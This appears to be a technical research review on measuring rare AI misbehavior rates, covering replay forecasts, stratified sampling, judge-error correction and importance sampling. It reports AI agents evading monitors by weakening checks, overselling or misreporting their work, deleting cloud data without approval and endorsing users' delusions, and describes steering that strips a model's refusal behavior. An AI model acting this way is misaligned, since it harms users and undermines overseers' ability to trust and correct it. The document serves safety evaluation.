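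To predict how a failure rate will change, OpenAI now compares two simulated rates, *r*(new → old) and *r*(old → old). If the replay makes a failure half as common for both models, the distortion cancels. OpenAI used this method to predict that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of turns with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol, the version it tested. The distortion doesn't cancel when the replay affects the two models differently. For example, if only the new model tends to use a browser for arithmetic, a fault in the simulated browser will distort only the new model's rate.

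Shifts in traffic are harder to remove, because people change what they ask. Williams and colleagues found that a category's rate often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. They conclude that the most recent traffic probably gives the best forecast.

### Public conversations in place of private logs

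Outside researchers can't sample OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public dataset. They took 100,000 of its conversations, regenerated the last reply in each with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

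This is a fairly good result for conversations people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. It suggests that, for common failures in ordinary chat, an estimate can remain fairly accurate despite large changes in which model wrote the earlier replies and what users asked about. But most of these conversations were very short. In a companion analysis, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note that about 67% of the sample had at most two user turns. In those tests, the new model saw no more than one earlier reply.

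Sheahan and Carroll extended the comparison to five models and 19 categories and found a weaker correlation, 0.65. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The largest errors came in six categories involving tool use and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or promising to keep working in the background. By a raw measure, errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 times they report across all misalignment categories, and a few rates close to zero may have inflated it. A second measure, which allows for sampling noise, still shows a statistically significant difference. They call for public collections of long conversations, including ones that involve tools and span several sessions.

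### Replaying the work of coding agents

A chat reply depends mostly on the text before it, but an agent's next step also depends on files, programs and websites, which may have changed since the original session. An unreleased model tested on the live versions could delete data or leak secrets, so Williams and colleagues had a second language model invent the response to each tool call. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI employees, using GPT-5.4's runs to simulate GPT-5.5.

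The tool simulator had four kinds of help. It could read the original run, so it could return the same result when the new model made the same call. It could execute commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time. It could look up how tools had responded in other sessions, and it had read-only access to network services. To measure realism, a judge model compared the real continuation with the simulated one, each shown after the shared prefix, and chose which it thought was real. Without the extra help, the judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds, it did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. Replaying GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 also produced rates of misaligned behavior close to the real ones.

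The judge's 49.5% success rate shows that typical simulated runs look right to it, but is weaker evidence about unusual runs. Suppose a network service fails in one real run in 1,000 and never in the simulation. The judge could use this difference in only one comparison in 1,000, so its success rate would hardly change. But Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so leaving them out could greatly affect the estimated misbehavior rate. The original run also helps less as the new model departs from it, and a long run gives the model more chances to do so.

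OpenAI has used the method for two later models. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. When employees began using the model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size. *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, describes a larger comparison, in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitoring model flagged severe misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but at rates this low, false alarms could make up much of either count. In both exercises, simulated runs passed as real about 42% of the time, which is lower than in the original study. The judge was a newer model, however, so the simulation had not necessarily become worse.

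These tests cover more of a session than the chat replays do. OpenAI keeps everything up to the user's last message and has the new model redo everything after it, which can include many tool calls. At least half of the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected had only one user request. If OpenAI's sessions are similar, many of its replays cover an agent's entire run, including any problems that build up along the way. But in a session with dozens of requests, an older model has done nearly all the work before the replay begins.

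### What this shows about long sessions

A uniform random sample of turns favors long sessions, because a session with 200 turns is 50 times as likely to supply a given test case as one with four. In the invented example from the first section, sessions longer than 100 turns make up 1% of sessions but a third of all turns, so a sample of 200,000 turns would include about 67,000 from long sessions. If the evaluator instead sampled 200,000 sessions and replayed the last turn of each, only about 2,000 of those turns would come from long sessions.

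OpenAI has sampled both individual user turns and whole conversations. Williams and colleagues describe sampling user turns for their main forecasts. For the WildChat test and the GPT-5.6 forecasts, OpenAI sampled conversations and replayed the last reply in each. Sampling conversations gives the failure rate on final turns, with every conversation counting equally. That rate can differ from the rate per turn because long conversations get less weight and because the model's behavior affects when users leave.

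Neither approach gives the misbehavior rate per session. In a sample that takes one turn from each conversation, 10 conversations that each went wrong once look the same as one conversation that went wrong 10 times.

Williams and colleagues don't report forecasts or errors separately by conversation length or turn number. Their median error of 1.5 times covers all turns together, including many with no history. In traffic with WildChat's average of 2.52 turns per conversation, 40% of turns are the user's first message. The forecasts could be accurate for first messages and poor at turn 150 without much effect on the overall figures. Late turns may also be too few to measure separately. If 1% of 200,000 sampled turns came after turn 100, finding no misbehavior in those 2,000 turns would rule out only rates above 150 per 100,000, by the rule of three. Most of the 20 categories have overall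 rates well below that.

A replay can misestimate the new model's misbehavior rate because the old model wrote the earlier replies, and a larger sample would not fix this. Suppose a dangerous reply becomes possible only after the model has agreed with a user's false belief, such as that the neighbors are spying on them. In each turn of a 100-turn conversation, the new model agrees with probability 1 in 1,000 and the old model with probability 1 in 10,000. Once either model has agreed, each later reply from the new model has a 1% chance of being dangerous. In conversations that the new model has conducted from the start, about 48 turns per 100,000 would be dangerous. In a replay of the old model's conversations, the rate would be about 5 per 100,000, because the old model agreed less often. If the old model had agreed more often than the new one, the replay would overestimate the rate.

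The error breakdown gives some evidence of how much this matters. GPT-5.4's own traffic includes its earlier replies and users' reactions to them, so comparing *r*(5.4 → 5.2) with *r*(5.4 → 5.4) measures the combined effect of an older model's history and any change in users or topics. In the tracked categories, this effect was at most a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI also reports that simulating several turns in a row did not meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments. Both findings are reassuring about ordinary chat, but they are averages over turns that mostly have short histories, they involve closely related models, and OpenAI gives no figures for the multi-turn experiments.

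The real rate of emotional reliance, which covers replies that encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot, was three times the forecast. Shifted prefixes account for an error of at most about 2.5 times, so unrealistic replay must explain at least part of the gap. One would expect such dependence to develop over many exchanges, but without a breakdown by length, we can't tell whether the cases the forecast missed came from long conversations.

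Even a perfect replay of single replies would miss some failures. The judge labels only the last reply, so it can miss harm that builds up across replies that each look acceptable. The old logs may also contain few conversations as long as those the new model will have. OpenAI tests separately for failures that emerge over long exchanges, using deliberately difficult simulated users, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

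Sample size limits how well replay can measure very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behavior occurring in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including the once-in-10-million failure that Williams and colleagues mention, even if replaying a conversation always revealed it. The chance is lower when the failure affects a single turn, because the evaluator must also cut the conversation in the right place. At WildChat's average conversation length, about one turn in 25 million would be bad, so a million replayed turns would have about a 4% chance of including one. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations where misbehavior is likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. They warn that this would still miss failures that arise only when people use a new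 model in ways absent from the old logs.

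## How can logged sessions be oversampled and graded without distorting the rate?

Suppose an evaluator has logs of 10 million sessions and enough reviewers to read 22,000. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling for replayed conversations, and it works equally well for grading what a released model did in these sessions.

### Weighting sessions by their chance of selection

In stratified sampling, the evaluator sorts the sessions into strata and draws a separate random sample from each. The strata can be based on session length, which the logs already record, or on a cheap classifier that flags, for example, sessions in which a user mentions self-harm or an agent deletes files. If running the classifier on every session would cost too much, the evaluator can run it on a large random sample and have people read some of those sessions. This method, called two-phase sampling, adds some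 uncertainty because the evaluator has to estimate the size of each stratum.

Let *π*ᵢ be the probability that the evaluator selects session *i* for review, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the session contains a failure and 0 if it does not. With *N* logged sessions, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator of the rate per session is

*p̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ

where the sum covers the reviewed sessions. A failed session that had a one-in-five chance of selection counts as five failures, to make up for similar sessions that nobody read. The estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is poor, provided that every session had some chance of selection.

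In this invented example, a classifier has flagged 10,000 of the 10 million sessions.

| Stratum | Sessions | Reviewed | Failures found | Weight of each | Estimated failures | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 5 | 200 | 140 to 270 |
| Not flagged | 9,990,000 | 20,000 | 0 | about 500 | 0 | 0 to 1,500 |

The estimate is 200 failures, or 2 per 100,000 sessions. If that is correct, a plain random sample of 22,000 sessions would have had a 64% chance of containing no failures. But the 1,500 in the last row, which comes from the rule of three, is far larger than the estimate. A single failure among the 20,000 unflagged sessions would have raised the estimate from 200 to about 700. The usual standard error formula understates this uncertainty because it treats a stratum with no observed failures as having no variance. It would give a range of roughly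 200 plus or minus 60.

Reading the other 8,000 flagged sessions would not change the 1,500 figure. The evaluator would have to read about 150,000 unflagged sessions to bring it down to 200. A better classifier would leave fewer failures in the unflagged stratum, but the evaluator could confirm this only by reading more unflagged sessions.

### How many sessions to review in each stratum

If every review costs the same, Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of reviews. It assigns reviews in proportion to a stratum's size multiplied by its standard deviation:

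*n*ₛ ∝ *N*ₛ √(*p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ))

Longer transcripts take more time to review, so the evaluator divides each stratum's share by the square root of its average review time. But the formula requires the failure rates *p*ₛ, which the evaluator is trying to estimate.

In the example, a guess of 2% for the flagged sessions is reasonable after a small pilot. The guess for the unflagged sessions matters more. The formula assigns about 2,700 of the 22,000 reviews to flagged sessions if the evaluator expects 10 failures among the unflagged ones, but about 300 if the evaluator expects 1,000. An evaluator who expects none would read only flagged sessions and never discover that the guess was wrong.

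*TS-Neyman* (2026) treats this as a sequential problem and learns the standard deviations from the same samples used for the estimate. When failures are very rare, however, an early sample of unflagged sessions will usually contain none and so give little guidance. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring because estimating the variances would take many labels. They instead allocated reviews to each stratum in proportion to its size and sampled risky items more heavily within it. On a set of handwritten digits that a model misread about 1% of the time, this cut the mean squared error roughly ninefold compared with random sampling of 100 items. On another set of digits, sampling risky items more heavily without strata worked better.

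The evaluator can also give each item its own selection probability instead of using strata. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to posts breaking a given policy. The system selects posts with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score, has a language model label them, and weights the results by the inverse of the selection probability. It adds a small constant to every score so that low-scoring posts can still be selected. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential.

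Favoring risky items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with violations in about 0.5% of posts, Dobi and colleagues found that sampling by risk score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. When they raised the score to the fourth power, a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score. A few posts with low scores and very large weights dominated the estimate, much as one unflagged failure would in the example above. Less accurate risk scores widened the interval by up to 63% but did not bias the estimate.

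These experiments used posts and single predictions. The arithmetic is the same for long sessions, but someone still has to decide whether each session contains a failure.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's sensitivity, *r*, is the share of real failures it catches, and its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless sessions it flags. The judge in the first section's example had a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Suppose it catches only 90% of real failures, and 100 of the 10 million sessions contain one. It will flag 90 real failures and about 10,000 harmless sessions, so less than 1% of its flags are correct. The measured rate is then about 101 per 100,000, when the true rate is 1 per 100,000.

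If the true rate is *p*, the judge will on average measure a rate of

*m* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening and which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language-model judges:

*p* = (*m* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*)

With the exact values of *r* and *f*, this recovers the true rate of 1 in 100,000. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate them by comparing the judge's labels with human ones. Checking the judge on 100,000 harmless sessions would turn up about 100 false alarms, give or take 10. The corrected rate would be 12 per 100,000 if the evaluator found 90 false alarms, and minus 10 per 100,000 if the evaluator found 110. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero, which is sensible but can make a noisy measurement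 look like evidence that the system never misbehaves.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *r* − *f* is small, as it is for a judge that barely does better than chance. Here *r* − *f* is about 0.9, but the correction is still unstable because *m* and *f* are nearly equal, so a small error in either one can be larger than the difference between them. People would have to check about 12 million harmless sessions just to bring the standard error down to the size of the true rate. If they read that many sessions at random instead, they would find about 120 failures and would not need the judge.

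Dobi and colleagues make their human-checked samples large enough to measure the false-positive rate precisely. They apply the correction only when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's bias approaches the smallest change they want to detect. In the example, false positives make up 99% of the measured rate.

A better use of such a judge is as the classifier in the stratified design. People who read all of the roughly 10,090 sessions it flags will find the 90 real failures without needing to know *f*. The ten failures the judge missed are among the 9.99 million unflagged sessions, and reading 20,000 of those would again rule out only more than about 1,500 missed failures.

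### Why long transcripts are harder to grade

A judge's error rates can change with session length, in which case a single correction for all sessions will be wrong. Suppose a judge grades every turn separately and flags one harmless turn in 1,000, independently of the others. It will flag 0.4% of harmless four-turn sessions and 18% of harmless 200-turn sessions, so long sessions would look much more dangerous even if they were no more dangerous than short ones.

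Sensitivity can fall in long sessions, which has the opposite effect. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared the verdicts of language-model judges with the majority verdicts of three people who labeled 200 examples of coding agents' work. The judges agreed well with people on narrow checks, such as which files the agent had read. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking all of its actions across long logs.

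*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) found a similar pattern with an agent that takes food and drink orders. The judge sometimes caught problems visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, but caught almost none that depended on the whole session. In one test, a user says she is allergic to dairy and then asks the agent to confirm her order anyway. A judge that reads only the final reply can't tell whether the order contains dairy.

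The study is small, and its test conversations had only five to nine user turns. Some of the misses also had simpler causes. In one batch, the automatic check passed all 100 conversations, although human review confirmed 23 defects. The check did not use the judge's quality scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge's scoring form also lacked suitable categories. In a later set, the judge filed 113 of its 114 notes about problems with order confirmation or cart contents under "brand voice". When a check flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the true rate.

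Grading only the last turn also misses failures that the model later repairs. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* instructs its judge to assess each session at its worst point. If an agent says that all tests pass and admits three turns later that one failed, the false claim still counts. Failures to act are especially hard to detect, because the judge has to check the entire transcript to establish, for example, that an agent never ran a required review.

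Grading whole sessions introduces its own errors. Tang and colleagues gave a language model entire coding sessions because a complaint in turn 8 may make sense only in light of an instruction in turn 3. The model extracted 29,896 apparent problems, and a second pass rejected 46% of them for lack of evidence. Human reviewers then judged 93% of a sample of the remaining problems to be real. The model's rating of how much damage a problem had caused matched the experts' final label only 64% of the time.

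Human labels contain errors too. When two people independently read 80 of the ordering conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine. Seven of their eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Evaluators should therefore measure a judge's error rates separately for long sessions, preferably with several readers per transcript. Measuring sensitivity this way requires a set of long sessions already known to contain the failure, which may not exist for very rare failures.

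### What the published rates measure

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. It found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of them, or about 1,140 conversations. In these, the chatbot did things like confirm a delusion or present fabricated information as fact. Model-written summaries describe the chatbot endorsing users' stories of persecution over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. In most groups of moderate and severe cases, the problem grew as the conversation went on. The published rate combines conversations of all lengths.

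The study used a two-phase design. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened every conversation and passed 110,233 of them (7.35%) to a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which graded only those. To find out what the screening missed, the team ran both models on 5,000 other conversations that users had rated. Screening had dropped 11.7% of those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm studied. If it dropped severe reality distortion at the same rate in the main sample, the estimated rate would rise from 0.076% to 0.086%. But it may have dropped more, because it discarded 93% of conversations in the main sample and only 78% of the rated ones.

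False positives could matter more. The severe cases are about 1% of the conversations that Opus graded, so a false-positive rate of 1% at that stage could account for nearly all of them. In a comparison on 50 conversations, across seven scales, Opus's severity ratings matched a human's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. Even if Opus had made no false alarms in those 50 conversations, a sample that small could rule out only false-positive rates above 6%. Sharma and colleagues caution that their method does not give high-precision estimates. The 0.076% is best read as a rough figure, even though sampling error alone would put it between about 0.072% and 0.080%.

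OpenAI's October 2025 estimates use a different denominator. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Because the second definition is broader, dividing one figure by the other would not show how concentrated such messages are among users. The weekly figure also can't be converted into an annual one without knowing how many of the same people are counted each week. If the same people showed these signs every week, the annual share would stay at 0.15%, but if different people did, it could approach 8%.

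OpenAI reported only relative changes in ChatGPT's own behavior in real traffic, such as a 65% fall in replies about suicide and self-harm that did not fully meet its standards. It warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

Transluce, a research organization, graded whole coding-agent sessions for two kinds of failure, monitor evasion and overselling. An agent evades monitoring when it weakens a check on its work without permission, and it oversells when it makes the work sound more complete or better tested than it is. The sessions came from the public SWE-chat collection and from Transluce's own staff.

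| Share of sessions | SWE-chat, any severity | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce, any severity | Transluce, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

A second model argued against every verdict of "severe" and could overturn it. This reduces false alarms but cannot recover severe cases that the judge missed.

The large difference between the two groups of users makes it risky to apply either rate elsewhere. One developer accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion in SWE-chat, possibly because that developer's instructions included explicit rules for code review. Sessions from one person are not independent, so an ordinary confidence interval based on 4,990 sessions is too narrow. Resampling whole users rather than individual sessions would give a more realistic interval. Many other sessions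 had no review process to evade, so the rate among sessions where evasion was possible must be higher than 1.9%.

Tang and colleagues, whose data overlap with SWE-chat, report 16,118 confirmed problems in 20,574 sessions, an average of 0.78 per session. The share of sessions with at least one problem may be lower than 78%, because a single session can contain several.

### What the logs leave out

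Weighting can't correct for sessions that had no chance of selection. Sharma and colleagues left out conversations in which users showed malicious intent, and their data cover only consumer accounts. SWE-chat contains sessions from developers who agreed to share them. If excluded sessions made up 10% of use and failed ten times as often as the others, the true overall rate would be 1.9 times the estimate, and reading more of the included sessions wouldn't correct this.

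User feedback is a poor guide to which sessions contain failures. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. At Pinterest, the measured rate of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. An evaluator who flagged sessions based on complaints would leave many failures in the unflagged stratum, where they are hardest to find.

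Some harm appears only after the session ends. Sharma and colleagues describe users who sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to say they regretted it. They found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations and had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because a conversation doesn't show a user's later regret unless the user returns to it. Similarly, Transluce often could not tell from a coding transcript how much a skipped test mattered, because that depended on the rest of the code. To find such harm, evaluators would need information from outside the session, such as later bug reports or the user interviews that Sharma and colleagues recommend.

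## How does importance sampling estimate a rare failure, and what happens over many turns?

Oversampling works only on existing sessions, so if none of the logged sessions contains a failure, no choice of weights will show how often the failure occurs. In importance sampling, the evaluator generates new sessions from a proposal, a substitute distribution in which the failure is more common. The evaluator then weights each session to correct for how much more or less likely the proposal made it.

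### The estimator

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of session *x* under the target distribution and *Q*(*x*) its probability under the proposal. Let *y*(*x*) be 1 if the session contains a failure and 0 if it does not. The misbehavior rate per session is a sum over all possible sessions:

*p* = Σ *P*(*x*)*y*(*x*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)] × *y*(*x*)

The second form is an average over sessions drawn from the proposal, so an evaluator who draws *N* of them can estimate the rate as

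*p̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ)*y*(*x*ᵢ), where *w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)

The ratio *w*(*x*) is the importance weight. A failure that the proposal makes 5,000 times likelier counts as one five-thousandth of a failure.

In an invented example, an agent doing a routine task deletes needed files in 2 of every 100,000 runs and leaks a password in 8 of every 100,000, for an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The proposal, an altered version of the agent, fails half the time. For simplicity, all runs with the same outcome have the same weight.

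| Outcome | Probability under the target | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes files | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| Leaks a password | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |
| No failure | 0.9999 | 0.5 | about 2 |

In 1,000 runs of the altered agent, about 500 fail. Their weights add up to 0.1, and dividing that sum by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. The relative error is about 3%. Plain sampling would need about 10 million runs to be as precise.

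The estimate is unbiased only if the proposal can produce every failure the target can, which means *Q*(*x*) must be above zero wherever *P*(*x*)*y*(*x*) is. If the altered agent never leaked passwords, the estimate would settle at 2 in 100,000, no matter how many runs the evaluator added.

The ideal proposal is *Q*\*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)*y*(*x*)/*p*. It produces only failures, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight then equals *p*, so a single run gives the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because doing so requires knowing *p*, but it shows what to aim for. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of any other proposal into two parts. If a share *r* of the proposal's sessions fail, the squared relative error is

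(1/*N*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *D*/*r*]

The first part shrinks as failures become more common under the proposal. In the second part, *D* measures how much the proposal's mix of failures differs from the target's mix. In the example, *D* is zero because the altered agent leaks passwords four times as often as it deletes files, just as the original does.

### Changing what the model is asked

An evaluator can make failures more common by changing either the inputs or the model that answers them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, changed the inputs. They fed eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of Spanish, to three small models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a model would rank a particular next token first. The models always chose the top-ranked token, so all the randomness came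 from the inputs.

The target tokens had probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 model calls. One importance sampling method treated each position in the input separately and favored tokens that tended to raise the target token's score. Another took a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, which let it find tokens that mattered only in combination. The first method worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

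Both methods beat an alternative that recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fitted a probability distribution to it, and extrapolated to the rare output, without searching for failing inputs. Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods that don't search, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a failing input. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. No search could find an input that produces a particular code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

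Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to learn a proposal for their templated mathematics problems from observed failures. They first drew each problem's names and numbers uniformly, then raised the probability of values that appeared often in the problems the model got wrong, and repeated this for ten rounds. In a problem about juggling, the model gpt-oss-20b made 82% of its errors when the problem used the fraction 2/7.

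They then mixed the learned proposal with the original distribution, drawing 10%, 30% or 50% of the problems from the original. With a 10% share, no weight can exceed 10. Even if the learned part is useless, the estimate is about as precise as plain sampling with a tenth as many runs.

The 156-fold saving came from one model on one template. No other pair of model and template reached a factor of 20, and some showed no gain. The saving also depended on counting a failure only when the majority of the model's 16 answers to a problem was wrong. With four answers per problem, the same model and template showed almost no saving. Majority voting removes random slips and leaves the errors that the input causes, which are the only ones this kind of proposal can target. The method also can't start improving its proposal until a round produces a failure.

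In both studies, the researchers generated the inputs themselves and so knew the probability of each one. But nobody can calculate the probability that a real person will write a given message, let alone a given series of 100 messages. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model to define the input distribution. For conversations, that model would be a user simulator, a language model that writes the user's side.

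### Changing how the model answers

Angell and colleagues kept each request fixed and made the model less safe with a form of activation steering. They averaged the model's internal activity on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction while the model writes makes it refuse less often.

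Stronger steering produces more harmful replies, but they resemble the original model's replies less, so the weights vary more. To keep the proposal close to the original model, Angell and colleagues mixed the steered model's probabilities with the original model's at every token, and let the steered model write only the beginning of a reply before switching back to the original. After the switch, the proposal and the original model give each token the same probability, so the rest of the reply doesn't change the weight. For each target model, they chose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point on a tenth of the requests, then used those settings for all the requests.

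In tests of five models on 313 harmful requests, importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 plain samples per request with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough for probabilities near 1 in 10,000. In tests of two models on questions that invited flattery or made-up facts, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the misbehavior was rarer.

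The comparison can't confirm much lower rates. For one request, the method estimated a 5 in a trillion chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful reply, and 10,000 plain samples are far too few to check a rate that low.

An estimate for one request may not apply to a paraphrase of it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more dangerous. One rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply from about 1 in a million to 19%. (They also used such estimates to forecast the risk from unseen requests.) In a conversation, small differences in wording accumulate at every turn, so the risk after one history may be a poor guide to the risk after similar ones.

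The judge's false alarms also cause more trouble. In the agent example, a real failure has a weight of 0.0002 and a harmless run has a weight of about 2, so one harmless run wrongly flagged by the judge counts as much as 10,000 real failures. False alarms add the same amount to the estimate on average as in plain sampling, but they now add it in large, infrequent jumps. Having people check every flagged run with a high weight can reduce the problem.

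### Training the proposal

Steering requires examples of the behavior, and choosing its settings requires harmful replies. Yang and colleagues point out that for a one-in-a-billion event, finding such examples is itself a rare-event problem. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a small set of adjustments to the model's learned parameters to maximize a substitute score that is informative before any failure has occurred. If the event is that a certain word appears, the score is the average log-probability the model gives that word at each step. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, they suggest scoring the deletion command, since the failure can't happen without it.

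A penalty discourages the altered model from moving too far from the original. The method adjusts its strength during training according to how much the importance weights vary. The event stays rare if the penalty is too strong, but the altered model can concentrate on a few routes to the event if it is too weak.

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events. The rarest had a probability of about 1 in a billion, but many were far more common. Most required a particular token to appear in the output. For example, given the opening "Once upon a time", GPT-2 Small produces the token "ThumbnailImage" within 50 tokens about 4 times in a billion. They could calculate these reference rates accurately because the model assigns a probability to every token at every step, including those it does not choose.

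For single-token events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method used over 800 times less computing than plain sampling on average, including training. For 50-token outputs and events between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, it needed about 1,100 samples after training to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, compared with about 92 million for plain sampling.

The savings shrank for events that could happen in more complicated ways. When three words had to appear in a given order, the largest saving was a factor of 35. When the words could appear in any order, it was 11. For the more common of these events, training took more computation than it saved. The models were also small by current standards. GPT-2 Small has about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 about 2.6 billion. No output exceeded 50 tokens, which is two or three sentences.

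### The weight of a whole conversation

The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of its messages, each given everything before it. At turn *t*, let *P*ₜ and *Q*ₜ be the probabilities that the target model and the proposal model give to the reply. Let *U*ₜ and *V*ₜ be the probabilities of the user's message under the target and under the proposal. The weight of a conversation with *n* turns is then

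*w* = (*U*₁/*V*₁ × … × *U*ₙ/*V*ₙ) × (*P*₁/*Q*₁ × … × *P*ₙ/*Q*ₙ)

The evaluator can calculate the second bracket by having both models score each reply. This requires token probabilities, which most companies do not provide in full to outsiders. If a model reasons before it answers, the calculation should include its reasoning tokens too.

The first bracket is a problem if *U*ₜ refers to real people, because nobody knows those probabilities. If the same user simulator writes the messages under both the target and the proposal, then *U*ₜ = *V*ₜ at every turn and the first bracket equals 1. An agent's tool responses also cancel if the tools respond in the same way to the same actions under both distributions.

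The estimate then holds only for conversations with that simulator. If real users would push back on a strange claim but the simulator accepts it, the estimated rate can be wrong by any amount, and running more sessions will not correct it. The simulator must also react sensibly to the proposal's unusual replies, because those are the replies that lead to failures.

Angell and colleagues proposed this multi-turn version, which uses a user simulator and a product of model ratios, but did not test it. They had limited computing power, so their experiments covered only single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

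### Why the weights fail as sessions grow

The product has more factors in a longer session, and small differences at each turn multiply. The effective sample size shows how much information is left:

*N*ₑ = (Σ *w*ᵢ)²/Σ *w*ᵢ²

*N*ₑ equals the number of sessions when all the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one session has nearly all the weight.

Suppose the logarithm of the weight follows a normal distribution and each turn independently adds 0.1 to its variance. That is a mild difference, since the ratio on a typical turn would be off by a factor of about 1.4. After *n* turns the variance is *σ*² = 0.1*n*. Weights must average 1 under the proposal, so the mean of the logarithm is −*σ*²/2. The average squared weight is then *e* to the power *σ*², and the effective sample size is about

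*N*ₑ ≈ *N* × *e*^(−*σ*²)

| Turns | Variance of the log-weight | Share of the draws that remains | Value of a million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 37% | 368,000 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.67% | 6,700 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0045% | 45 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.0000002% | less than 1 |

After 100 turns, a million sessions give an effective sample size of about 45. With 200-turn sessions, the evaluator would need about 22 billion to match that. The normal distribution makes the arithmetic easy, but the problem also arises with other distributions. Yang and colleagues note that the effective share of the sample always equals *e* to the power of minus the Rényi divergence of order two, a standard measure of the distance between the two distributions. If each turn contributes independently, the divergences add up, and the share falls exponentially with the number of turns.

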